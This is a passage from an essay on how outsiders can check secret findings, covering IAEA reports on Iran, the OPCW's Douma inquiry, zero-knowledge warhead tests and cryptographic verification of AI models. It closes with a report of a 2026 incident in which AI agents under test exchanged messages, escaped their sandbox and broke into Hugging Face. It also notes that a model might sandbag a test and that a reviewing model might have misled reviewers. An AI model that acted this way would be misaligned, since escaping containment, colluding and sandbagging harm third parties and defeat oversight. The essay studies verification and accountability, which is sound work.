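The public Safeguards Statement gives the IAEA's conclusions by group of states. For one group, which gives inspectors more access, the IAEA found no sign that anyone had diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities. It calls this the "broader conclusion". For states that give inspectors less access, it concludes only that the material they declared stayed in peaceful use. The statement includes little of the evidence for these conclusions.

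Governments discuss the full report in public when it suits them. Shimizu (2026), in *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, noted "with satisfaction" that Japan had received the broader conclusion every year since 2004. A state with a worse result has less reason to mention it, but its rivals on the Board can do so.

The reports on Iran are much more detailed and usually reach the public twice. The IAEA sent a typical one, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), to member states on 4 June 2026, marked "For official use only". Reuters quoted it as a confidential report the same day, in Dawn's *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume* (2026). The Board released the full text at its meeting on 10 June. Iran's reply is also public. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA Board of Governer*, Najafi (2026) referred the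 Board that day to a note the IAEA had circulated, which set out Iran's objections.

Six days is short compared with the years that access cases take in the EU courts. But outsiders cannot require the Board to release a report, and there is no appeal if it does not.

In the meantime, outsiders depend on what journalists choose to quote, which can mislead them. After another leak in November 2026, *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, described the Bushehr power plant as the only facility inspected in Iran "since last June", apparently meaning June 2025. But Director General Rafael Grossi had told the Board a year earlier, in a statement published by the IAEA (2025), that inspectors had returned to many of the sites that the June 2025 attacks had not damaged. Four Western governments said inspections had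 been limited to Bushehr since February 2026, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026), which fits Grossi's statement.

### The report of November 2011

The IAEA sent its most disputed report on Iran to the Board on 8 November 2011. A long annex covered "possible military dimensions", meaning signs that Iran had worked on a nuclear weapon. The IAEA concluded that Iran had done work relevant to such a weapon under a structured programme before the end of 2003, and that some of it might have continued. A research group in Washington put a leaked copy online the same day, and the Board released the report ten days later.

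Much of the evidence came from other governments. One member state had supplied over a thousand pages of documents, and more than ten had contributed material. The IAEA said it had compared this material with its own findings and judged it credible overall. Iran said the documents were forgeries. Outsiders could read the IAEA's reasoning but not the documents, and the IAEA did not name most of the states that had supplied them. Outsiders therefore could not tell how many of the sources were independent.

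Outsiders could partly check the IAEA's claim that Iran had built a large steel chamber for explosives tests at Parchin, a military site. Independent analysts searched commercial satellite images and found a building that seemed to fit. The images could not show what was inside, and Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, publicly doubted that the chamber would have been suitable for such tests.

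In its final assessment in December 2015, the IAEA concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort at weapons work before the end of 2003, that some work had continued after that, and that there were no credible signs of it after 2009. Israel later published parts of an archive that its agents had taken from Tehran in 2018. This material broadly supported the IAEA's account of the earlier period, though the support is weaker because Israel had a stake in the result.

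Iran still raises this objection. Iran Front Page's *Iran Slams IAEA Report As 'politically Motivated'* reports an Iranian official's complaint that a later IAEA report, from May 2025, concentrated on old disputes over material "presented by Israel". A hostile state can supply a genuine document, but its involvement is a fair reason to examine the evidence more closely. However, only the IAEA and the supplier can examine it.

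### Iran's case against the leaks

Iran has complained about leaks since at least 2005. In the 2021 letter it objected that more than a thousand people, including diplomats who had left their posts but still had active accounts, could open the reports on the IAEA's website for member states. It wanted the IAEA to send reports only to Board members, to leave out details such as amounts of nuclear material in grams, and to publish nothing without Iran's consent.

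Iran's agreement gives some support to the argument about consent. It allows publication of summarised information if the states concerned agree, and a report listing quantities at each facility is hardly a summary. But the agreement also lets the IAEA give the Board the specific information it needs. In November 2025 the Board told Grossi to report the locations, quantities, chemical forms and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium, along with Iran's stocks of centrifuges, the machines that enrich it. The IAEA's position is weaker when the Board then releases the same details to everyone.

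Iran also says that leaks put its sites at risk. Its 2005 letter asked the IAEA to consider "the potential threat of armed attacks", which seemed more plausible after Israel and the United States bombed the sites twenty years later. *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026), from Iran's official news agency IRNA, reports the further claim that someone used leaked information to sabotage facilities. No public evidence settles whether this is true.

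The problem with this argument is that the United States and Israel both belong to the IAEA. Their diplomats can read the reports on Iran before any journalist does, and both countries have large intelligence services. Keeping the reports from the public would therefore do little to keep them from the governments most likely to attack, and would mainly affect people who have no other source.

Iran's suggestion of sending reports only to Board members has the same weakness, because the United States sits on the Board.

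### After the inspectors lost access

Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. In September it agreed with Iran on how to resume inspections, and inspectors returned to some undamaged sites, but Iran ended the agreement on 20 November after the IAEA's Board passed a resolution criticising Iran. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped.

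By June 2026 Iran had 22 declared nuclear facilities and one smaller location, and inspectors had recently visited only Bushehr. The IAEA said plainly that it could no longer verify the size of Iran's uranium stockpile, how many centrifuges Iran had, or whether enrichment had stopped. This was probably the most useful thing it could tell outsiders at that point, and it revealed no secrets.

For some of its remaining claims, the IAEA relied on satellite images that anyone can buy:

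| IAEA's claim | What outsiders could check | What they had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in March 2026 damaged buildings at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Khondab | The damage, in commercial satellite images | Very little |
| Vehicles regularly moved around a tunnel entrance at Isfahan | The vehicles, in similar images | That uranium had been in the tunnels. The IAEA did not know what the vehicles carried |
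| Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the attacks began in June 2025 | Whether the figure fits earlier published reports | The IAEA's measurements of 432.9 kg and its estimate of the rest |
| Iran has a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan | Almost nothing | Iran's declaration and the IAEA's account of it |

The third claim matters most. Uranium for weapons is usually enriched to about 90%, and Grossi has said that this stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. Outsiders cannot weigh the uranium, but Iran had strong reason to object if the IAEA exaggerated the amount. In a long letter in 2021, Iran complained that the IAEA published amounts in too much detail, but did not say that they were wrong. This is decent evidence that the figures were about right, at least at that time.

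The Isfahan plant shows how soon the IAEA reaches the limit of what it knows when it lacks access. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. By November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was. Diplomats believed it was in the tunnels, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but one senior diplomat said its location remained unknown.

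The IAEA also reported that month that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. This means that the IAEA can't tell whether material was diverted, not that it is accusing Iran of diverting it. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) made this point at the time, adding that readers could not yet get the full report, only the news agencies' extracts.

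Governments drew opposite conclusions from the same report. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and quoted Grossi's view that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out. Iran, Russia and China had declared the day before that inspections could resume fully only once the attacks and threats ended. Iran also worried about secrecy because the United States was offering up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, and it asked the IAEA to ensure that nobody misused what inspectors learned.

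An outsider can learn something from these statements without believing either side, because it is fairly safe to accept a fact on which hostile governments agree. Neither group claimed that inspectors had seen the missing uranium or denied that Iran was keeping them out of the bombed sites.

### How the OPCW classifies information

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* sets out the chemical weapons treaty's own rules on secrecy. It requires the OPCW to classify information by clear criteria and be able to justify how long the information stays secret. Inspectors must be as unintrusive as their task allows, and an inspected state can point out equipment or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection.

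The OPCW has three levels of classification, in rising order of sensitivity: OPCW Restricted, OPCW Protected and OPCW Highly Protected. Under its guidelines, the level depends on how much damage disclosure could do, including to states, companies, the treaty and the OPCW itself, and on how much of an advantage it could give someone. Counting damage to the OPCW is a weakness, because it could let the organisation treat a document as sensitive partly because it would be embarrassing.

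The OPCW can release information about a state if that state expressly consents. Otherwise, it can release classified information only through procedures that keep strictly to the needs of the treaty. The member states last revised these procedures, along with the rules on classification and breaches, in November 2017 (OPCW, 2017).

The OPCW has a Confidentiality Commission that can consider disputes between the organisation and a member state over breaches of confidentiality. The OPCW's Preparatory Commission was drafting this body's rules before the treaty took effect. Iran would like the IAEA to have a similar body. The Confidentiality Commission exists to protect states whose secrets have leaked, and members of the public, such as journalists and scientists, cannot appeal to it when they want the OPCW to release something.

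### The attack in Douma

On 7 April 2018, during a Syrian government offensive, dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. Rescuers and opposition activists blamed a chemical attack from the air. Syria and Russia denied it and said the scene had been staged. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites a week later, before OPCW inspectors had reached the town. Any clear finding on whether there had been a chemical attack would therefore have embarrassed either these three powerful member states or Syria and Russia.

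The OPCW's fact-finding team entered Douma on 21 April, two weeks after the attack, when Syrian and Russian forces controlled the area. It took samples, interviewed witnesses and examined two yellow gas cylinders. One lay on a roof terrace over a hole in the concrete, in a building where videos had shown many bodies. The other lay on a bed in a top-floor apartment with a hole in the ceiling.

In its final report of 1 March 2019, the team found reasonable grounds to conclude that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon. The team had no authority to say who was responsible. It had asked three outside experts to study the cylinders and reported that the damage was consistent with a fall from above. It acknowledged that it could not link the victims' symptoms to a particular chemical without samples from the dead or autopsy records.

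### The leaked assessment

In May 2019 a group of British academics published a leaked OPCW document that reached a different conclusion. The document, dated two days before the final report, was an assessment of the cylinders by Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer who had visited the sites. He thought it more likely that people had placed both cylinders by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them.

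He argued that the damage to the cylinders did not match the damage to the buildings, and that the hole in the roof terrace looked more like one made by an explosive shell. More leaks followed later that year. A second former inspector had protested in 2018 that managers were changing an interim report in a misleading way. According to leaked minutes, toxicologists had also told OPCW staff that the victims' symptoms did not fit chlorine.

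The critics drew several complaints from this:

- The final report did not mention that an engineer who had seen the cylinders disagreed.
- The chlorine-containing compounds in the samples were present at very low levels, and the report did not give the amounts.
- The OPCW did not name the outside experts or publish their full calculations, so other engineers could not compare them with Henderson's.

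José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, supported the critics' demand for a hearing. In October 2020 Russia tried to have him brief the UN Security Council, but members voted against it.

### The OPCW's reply

The Director-General, Fernando Arias, first answered that Henderson's assessment dealt with how the cylinders had arrived and so pointed towards who was responsible. He said this was outside the fact-finding team's mandate, so the OPCW had told Henderson to pass the assessment to a new team with the power to identify perpetrators. But the final report itself discussed whether falling cylinders could have caused the damage, and it is hard to see why the mandate covered the report's opinion on this but not Henderson's.

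The OPCW had a better answer on the explosive shell. Its fact-finding team had considered an explosion and thought it unlikely, because the terrace lacked the pattern of fragments that an explosive device leaves.

In February 2020 the OPCW published the findings of outside investigators who had examined the leaks. They concluded that both former inspectors had deliberately broken their duty of confidentiality. They also reported that Henderson had not been a member of the fact-finding team, had played only a minor supporting role, and had written the assessment without authorisation and with incomplete information. The second inspector had left in August 2018, before the team did most of its analysis. Arias said the two men were not whistleblowers and could not accept that the evidence did not support their views.

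The timing is a serious point against the critics, because someone who leaves an investigation halfway through can honestly believe that its early evidence is weak and not know what came later. But the inquiry examined who had broken confidentiality rules and did not test Henderson's calculations, so its findings don't show whether he was right about the cylinder.

The new team investigated who was responsible and reported on 27 January 2023. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders, killing 43 people it had identified. It took statements from 66 witnesses and considered data on 70 samples. It also examined other explanations, including that the attack was staged, and said it had found no concrete information to support them. Syria and Russia rejected the report.

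This second report is the OPCW's strongest reply because it directly addresses the critics' alternative. But it came nearly four years after the leak, and the same organisation wrote both reports.

### What outsiders could check in Douma

Outsiders could check more of this than the OPCW's rules suggest, because activists and Russian television crews, on opposing sides, had both filmed the buildings. In June 2018 *The New York Times* and the research group Forensic Architecture used such footage to build a three-dimensional model of the roof terrace, and concluded that the cylinder had fallen from an aircraft. They published this eight months before the OPCW's final report, so they could not have copied its conclusion.

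The reconstruction is evidence about where the cylinder came from, but it is much weaker evidence about what was in the air. Outsiders had to trust the inspectors' handling of the samples, the laboratories' chemical analysis and the witness interviews. The OPCW had a good reason to protect witnesses, since many still had relatives living under the government they were accusing.

Governments' intelligence added little that outsiders could use. France published a short assessment blaming Syria on the day of the air strikes, and Russia presented witnesses in The Hague who said there had been no attack. Both governments had already taken a public position, and the dispute, unlike the one over Iran, left few agreed facts.

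Nobody can examine the cylinders again. The OPCW had asked Syria to keep them as they were, but in 2021 Syria reported that an air strike had destroyed them. Only the inspectors' measurements and photographs remain, and those are mostly confidential.

On balance, the evidence favours the OPCW's conclusion, which is supported by the outside reconstruction and the experts whom the fact-finding team consulted. But the critics have shown that the organisation handled disagreement badly. It could have published Henderson's assessment in 2019 with a technical reply, as the US biosecurity board published its minority's reasons in the bird flu case. Henderson's dissent was a governance record, and its calculations would not have helped anyone to make a chemical weapon, but the OPCW protected it as if it were much more dangerous.

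### Why a developer would be harder to judge

The IAEA and the OPCW inspect other people's activities, whereas a single international developer would produce most of the evidence about its own. Nearly everything that helped outsiders in the two disputes would therefore be different for such a developer.

An inspected state knows what its facilities contain and will usually object if inspectors overstate it, while its rivals will object if inspectors understate it. Iran and the United States, for example, both read the IAEA's reports, and each looks for mistakes that the other would prefer to ignore. But if an AI developer described its own model wrongly, there might be no outsider with both the knowledge and the motive to correct it.

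Hostile member states might still do some of this work if they helped to run the developer and could read its files. Their distrust of each other would make them useful readers. But they would also share responsibility for the project, and a government that had approved a dangerous experiment would have a reason to keep quiet about it. Russia had nothing to lose by attacking the OPCW's Douma report, but it would have if its own officials had approved the work.

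Physical evidence would also help less with AI. A bomb crater is visible from space, and people with phones filmed the cylinders in Douma. Satellite images can show that a data centre exists and roughly how large it is, but not what a model inside it can do.

The IAEA keeps secrets partly because it needs states to admit its inspectors, and Iran has shown how easily a state can stop doing so. A developer does not need anyone's permission to look at its own test results or meeting minutes. Publishing its approvals and dissents would not put that access at risk, so it ought to be more open about them than an inspectorate. It would still have to protect hazard details and some secrets of the states and companies that supplied it.

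## Warhead verification: checking a claim without seeing the secret

Weapons inspectors normally see secret information and promise not to reveal it. Since 2012, physicists and cryptographers have worked on a test that would let an inspector confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead without learning anything about its design, so nobody would have to trust the inspector with the secret. Researchers are developing similar methods for AI that would let an outsider check a claim about a model without seeing its weights or the dangerous questions used to test it.

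### The inspector's problem

Arms treaties between the United States and Russia have mostly limited missiles, bombers and other delivery systems, which are large and fairly easy to count. A treaty that limited warheads would need more intrusive checks, as Perry (2025) explains in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*. A country might hand over a fake for dismantling and hide the real warhead. An inspector could expose the fake by imaging it with neutrons, much as a doctor uses X-rays, but an image of a real warhead would reveal its design.

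The older solution is an information barrier, a device that measures the warhead but shows the inspector only a green or red light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explain why neither side can easily trust it. The host, which owns the warhead, must be sure the device does not leak its measurements, and the inspector must be sure the host has not rigged the device to approve fakes. Complicated electronics make both checks harder.

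Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a test that never records the secret image during the inspection. They presented the idea in 2012 and published a more developed version in *Nature* in 2014. The test borrows the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, a procedure that convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

### Marbles and neutrons

Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the idea with two cups of marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that both cups hold the same number without telling him the number. If each cup holds 30, she secretly puts 70 marbles in each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup she empties into which bucket, and then he counts 100 marbles in each. He would also have counted 100 if the cups had held 45 marbles each and the buckets 55, so he learns only that the cups match.

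Suppose Alice cheats, and the cups hold 30 and 20. She can prepare buckets of 70 and 80, but this works only if Bob happens to pair each cup with the bucket she intended. He has a 50% chance of catching her in each round, so she is unlikely to go undetected for many rounds.

The warhead test follows the same steps:

1. **Agreeing on a total.** The two sides agree on the count each detector should show at the end. It equals the count the neutron beam would produce with no object in the way.
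2. **Preloading the detectors.** The host takes neutron images of a warhead in private. It then exposes each detector to just enough neutrons to make up for those the warhead will block.
3. **Choosing at random.** The host presents the objects for inspection, a reference warhead that the inspector believes is genuine, and a preloaded set of detectors for each. The inspector decides at random which set goes with which object.
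4. **Exposing the objects.** Neutrons pass through each object and add to the count already in its detectors.
5. **Counting.** If an object matches the reference, all its detectors show the agreed total, apart from random noise.

The detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. They have no electronics to tamper with, and they can be preloaded because they keep their bubbles between exposures.

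The noise must not reveal anything either. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its average. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson, so the average and variance of the final count both equal the agreed total, however much of it came from the preload. The inspector could therefore have generated counts with the same distribution without a warhead.

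For example, suppose the agreed total is 1,000 and a genuine warhead adds 400 counts at one detector. The host preloads 600, so the total is 1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 32 (the square root of 1,000). If the host substitutes a fake that adds only 300 counts, the total averages 900, which is about three standard deviations too low. A genuine warhead would produce a total that low less than once in a thousand measurements.

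A longer exposure makes the test more sensitive. With ten times as many neutrons, the same fake would remove 1,000 counts from a total of 10,000, while the standard deviation would rise only to 100. The difference would then be ten standard deviations.

The host could also prepare a preload that matches the fake, as Alice did with her second bucket, so the inspector chooses the pairing. With one reference and one fake, the inspector has 50% confidence after the first round and 95% after the fifth, according to Glaser and Goldston (2015) in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*.

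### The 2016 experiment

The *Nature* paper relied on computer simulations. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of the method on real objects. The team used patterns of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes instead of warheads, and hid them under an aluminium hood. Each object stood between a neutron source and seven preloaded detectors. The team repeated each test ten times and added up the counts, for an expected total of 1,191 bubbles per detector.

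| Object under the hood | Chance that a matching object would give counts at least this far off |
|---|---|
| Same pattern as the reference | 47% |
| Pattern reversed left to right | Practically zero |
| One steel cube added | Practically zero |
| One steel cube removed | Practically zero |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 1.3% |

The matching object gave the flat counts the theory predicts, and three of the four fakes were obvious. The aluminium substitution was much harder to detect. An inspector who rejected every object with a result that unusual would also reject about one genuine object in 77. Philippe and colleagues suggest repeating the test or using a stricter criterion for differences this small.

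The experiment demonstrated the principle well, but it used one viewing angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. Later work has tried other techniques. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, inspectors could still infer an upper limit on the object's mass, though a thicker filter would make that limit too loose to be useful. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* notes that the best protocol is "still not entirely formulated" despite decades of research.

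### What matching counts leave open

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government nuclear weapons lab, reviewed the proposal in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They point out that it proves only that the objects are alike. If the host presented only identical empty containers, they would all pass. The inspector therefore needs at least one warhead known to be real, perhaps taken from a deployed missile, and someone has to guard it between inspections.

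The test also protects the secret only when it succeeds, because uneven counts reveal part of the preload and therefore part of the design. An honest host could accidentally leak information by placing a warhead slightly out of line or running the beam for too long. John Finney of University College London told Physics World that the leak has an advantage, because a host that tampers with the preload risks exposing its own secrets.

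To protect honest hosts, Glaser and Goldston suggest photographing the detectors without developing the film. The host would then check the detectors in private before letting the inspector read them. If the host altered the detectors during this check, the photographs would show it.

In cryptography, an ordinary zero-knowledge proof of this kind convinces only the person who takes part, because the two sides could have invented the transcript together. Marleau and colleagues note that other countries may want assurance that the host and the inspector did not collude. The public would want the same assurance, so a test that keeps secrets from the inspector may still require everyone else to trust the inspector.

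### Deciding who learns what

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues have a more general name for such arrangements. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) describe systems that enforce rules, set in advance, about who may learn what, when, and what they may do with it. They call this structured transparency and divide it into five parts, which fit the warhead test well:

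| Part | What it means | In the warhead test |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can process information without seeing it | The inspector compares warheads without seeing an image of either |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work back from the result to the secret | Flat counts say nothing about the design |
| Input verification | The recipient can check where the information came from | The reference warhead comes from a trusted source |
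| Output verification | The recipient can check the processing | The inspector picks the pairings and tests the detectors |
| Flow governance | People with a stake in the information have guarantees about its use | Both sides agree on the procedure beforehand |

Trask and colleagues also describe a "bundling problem", in which people have to reveal more than the fact they want to prove. A customer who shows a driver's licence to prove their age at a bar also reveals their address. Minutes that record both a vote and a capability finding cause the same problem. Outsiders can rarely check a redaction, but cryptography can sometimes let them check a claim about what remains secret.

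### Sealing a test report with a hash

The simplest method is to publish a hash of a document. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, or to recover a long, unpredictable document from its hash.

Suppose an AI developer finishes a secret test report and publishes its hash that day. If it releases the report five years later, anyone can compute the report's hash and check it against the published one. A match proves that nobody has altered the report since. If the report is short and predictable, such as "passed" or "failed", an outsider could hash both possibilities and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

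Anthropic used hashes in April 2026, when it announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws. It could not safely describe most of them because the software's makers had not yet fixed them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that this made some claims hard to verify. They published hashes of documents on several flaws and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those affected.

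This works well for hazard detail that becomes harmless once someone fixes the flaw. A hash can show that a report existed and has not changed, but not that it is true. It also can't force anyone to release the document. Anthropic set its own deadline, but an international developer would need a rule that somebody else could enforce.

A dishonest developer could also seal two contradictory reports and later release only the flattering one. This would be harder if the developer had to number every report and publish its hash in a single public list. Outsiders could then see that report 47 existed and ask why the developer never released it. They would learn more from such a list than from the EU Council's public register, which leaves out many classified documents.

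Arms control experts considered this idea long before AI developers used it. A 2005 report by the US National Academies suggested that countries exchange sealed declarations of their nuclear stockpiles and open them gradually. Perry proposes a more detailed system with a chain of sealed records for each warhead. It combines American and Russian hash functions, so neither country has to rely on the other's cryptography. The system still depends on each country keeping accurate records.

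### Testing hidden weights on secure hardware

A sealed report does not show whether the developer ran the test honestly. Secure hardware could help with that. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which even the computer's owner cannot look into or alter. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use one in *Attestable Audits* to let a developer and an auditor who distrust each other run a test together:

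1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test.
2. The protected area proves to both sides that it is running the approved software.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test.
4. The protected area runs the test and produces a single overall score.
5. The hardware signs a statement linking that score to the hashes of the model and the test, and the statement goes into a public log.

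The auditor tests the model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the questions. The public could see that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, while all the hazard details stayed secret. Users could later check that the model they are using is the one that was tested.

The prototype worked, but only for a small model, a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters that Schnabl and colleagues compressed to fit into the protected area. It produced about two tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. They expect graphics processors with secure hardware to bring the cost down to about five times the ordinary cost. But the largest models need many processors working together, which the secure hardware they considered did not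 support.

Everyone must also trust the company that makes the hardware. Running the same test on several companies' hardware makes a false score harder to produce, but it also makes the weights easier to steal, because a thief needs to break into only one system. This could become a political problem for a single international developer, since the states that make the hardware might also help run the developer.

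### Proving which model produced a result

Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust a hardware company. The developer would publish a hash-like commitment to its model, then attach to each answer a mathematical proof that the committed model produced it. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights.

Until recently this was far too slow to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from a seven-billion-parameter model. It estimates that another system would need 23 days of preparation and then 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a thirteen-billion-parameter model.

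Newer methods are much faster, partly because they prove less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares its method with an older one that took 388 seconds on a seven-billion-parameter model. The new method commits to the whole computation in about six milliseconds, then opens selected parts for checking. But those parts include some of the model's weights, which a developer of dangerous models might refuse to reveal.

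In the November 2026 preprint *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026), an independent researcher, tries to keep all the weights hidden by proving random samples of the computation. He reports that his system took 450 seconds to produce a proof for a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and that an ordinary processor could check the proof in about ten milliseconds. He says that formally showing this version leaks nothing is still an open problem.

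Under the default settings, a company could also replace just under half of the tokens in an answer and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch companies that save money by secretly using a cheaper model. They may be adequate for that, but not for a safety test, where a developer might need to change only a few words to hide a dangerous answer. Lowering the limit to 10% would make each proof about 6.6 times as expensive, and a few altered words could still fall below it.

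Other researchers want to prove how a developer trained a model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Each proof covers a challenge of only 512 tokens, a tiny fraction of a large model's training data.

### Checking a sample of the records

Much of what outsiders want to know is in ordinary records, such as approvals, incident reports and test logs. No cryptographic proof can show whether an incident report is accurate. Somebody has to read it and compare it with other evidence, but a cleared reviewer does not have to read every record.

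Suppose a developer has 200 secret records and 10 of them are false. A reviewer picks 20 at random. The chance that the first is true is 190 in 200, the chance that the second is also true is 189 in 199, and so on. Multiplying all twenty fractions gives a 34% chance of missing every false record, so the reviewer has about a 66% chance of finding at least one.

| Records checked | Chance of finding a false one if 10 are false | Chance if only 1 is false |
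|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66% | 10% |
| 50 | 95% | 25% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 50% |

Sampling is therefore a good way to catch widespread falsification, but it can easily miss a single false record, which is a serious weakness if that record concerns the most dangerous experiment. The reviewer should read all the records of major decisions and sample only the routine ones.

The figures also assume the reviewer recognises every false record on sight. If the reviewer spots only half, the chance of success with 20 records falls from 66% to about 40%. An expert who checks 20 records carefully could therefore do as well as a larger team that skims them.

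The developer should also publish a hash of every record before the reviewer chooses the sample. Otherwise the developer could correct the chosen records and leave the rest false. For the same reason, the warhead inspector chooses only after the host has preloaded the detectors. Marleau and colleagues consider this late choice one of the most valuable parts of the proposal.

### The wrong question and the missing record

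A proof is useful only if the statement it proves is informative. An AI developer could prove that its model scored 2% on a test of biological knowledge, but the test might be too easy to reveal anything dangerous, or the model might have deliberately underperformed. Secure hardware would still sign the misleading score. Outsiders therefore need a say in which tests the developer runs. If the developer publishes a general description of each test, they can debate the choice without seeing any hazardous details.

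Finding undeclared items is harder than checking declared ones. Even a perfect warhead test cannot reveal a warhead that the host never declared. Glaser and Goldston call this problem very important but set it aside. Nuclear inspectors have to address it, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the IAEA checks whether declarations are complete as well as correct. Similarly, a reviewer who samples 200 records from a developer's list will not find a record that the developer left off it.

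To find such gaps, a reviewer needs evidence that the developer cannot easily edit. Training a large model takes a lot of computing time, so the reviewer could compare the declared training runs with the data centres' electricity bills and processor logs. A large secret run might show up as unexplained use. An unrecorded objection at a meeting would leave no such trace, and outsiders would probably learn of it only if an attendee told them.

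## The outside reviews of the Hugging Face breach of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that can use a computer and work through a task over many steps. OpenAI let three outside researchers read the agents' logs. The researchers published their findings six weeks after the breach, on the same day as OpenAI's report, and disagreed with OpenAI about what the agents were trying to achieve. But OpenAI had set the limits of their review, which did not cover OpenAI's failure to stop the attack.

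### Six weeks from breach to report

The agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what they could do. They were supposed to work separately and without access to the internet. Instead, many of them found a way to exchange messages, got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI gives most of these dates in its technical report:

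- 11–13 July: the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the breach.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.
- 20 July: after an internal alert the day before, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. It told the public the next day.
- 29 July: OpenAI agreed terms with the outside reviewers.
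- 26 August: OpenAI and the reviewers published their reports.

OpenAI linked its agents to the breach partly because Hugging Face had already investigated. When OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among its agents' files, Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI might have taken longer to identify its agents if Hugging Face had kept quiet.

### What the reviewers could read

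Two of the reviewers came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe their terms in unusual detail:

| | What the reviewers got | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days at OpenAI, over three visits | OpenAI had first planned two days |
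| Messages between agents | About 1.2 million entries | They came from the main message board only |
| Agents' transcripts | About 1,300, including the agents' written reasoning | Most lacked small parts |
| Staff | Conversations with nine researchers | Reviewers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves |
| The main model involved | No access | OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either |
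| Money | No fee, but about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models | |
| Publication | Their own report | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the scope and terms of the review |

The second and third visits greatly changed the review. At first the reviewers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out in a draft that this set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The reviewers say they substantially revised their report as a result. A company that chooses the evidence can mislead reviewers unintentionally, for example by searching only for break-ins and so leaving out whatever else the agents were doing.

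The reviewers also tested whether the larger set was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had sent each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, but it would have been hard to falsify both consistently in a few weeks.

A more serious weakness is that three people could not read so much material in six days. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise it, although this OpenAI model was one of the two involved in the attack. It made errors that the reviewers took some time to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying but cannot rule out that it did. They could check selected passages by hand but mostly had to accept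 its work.

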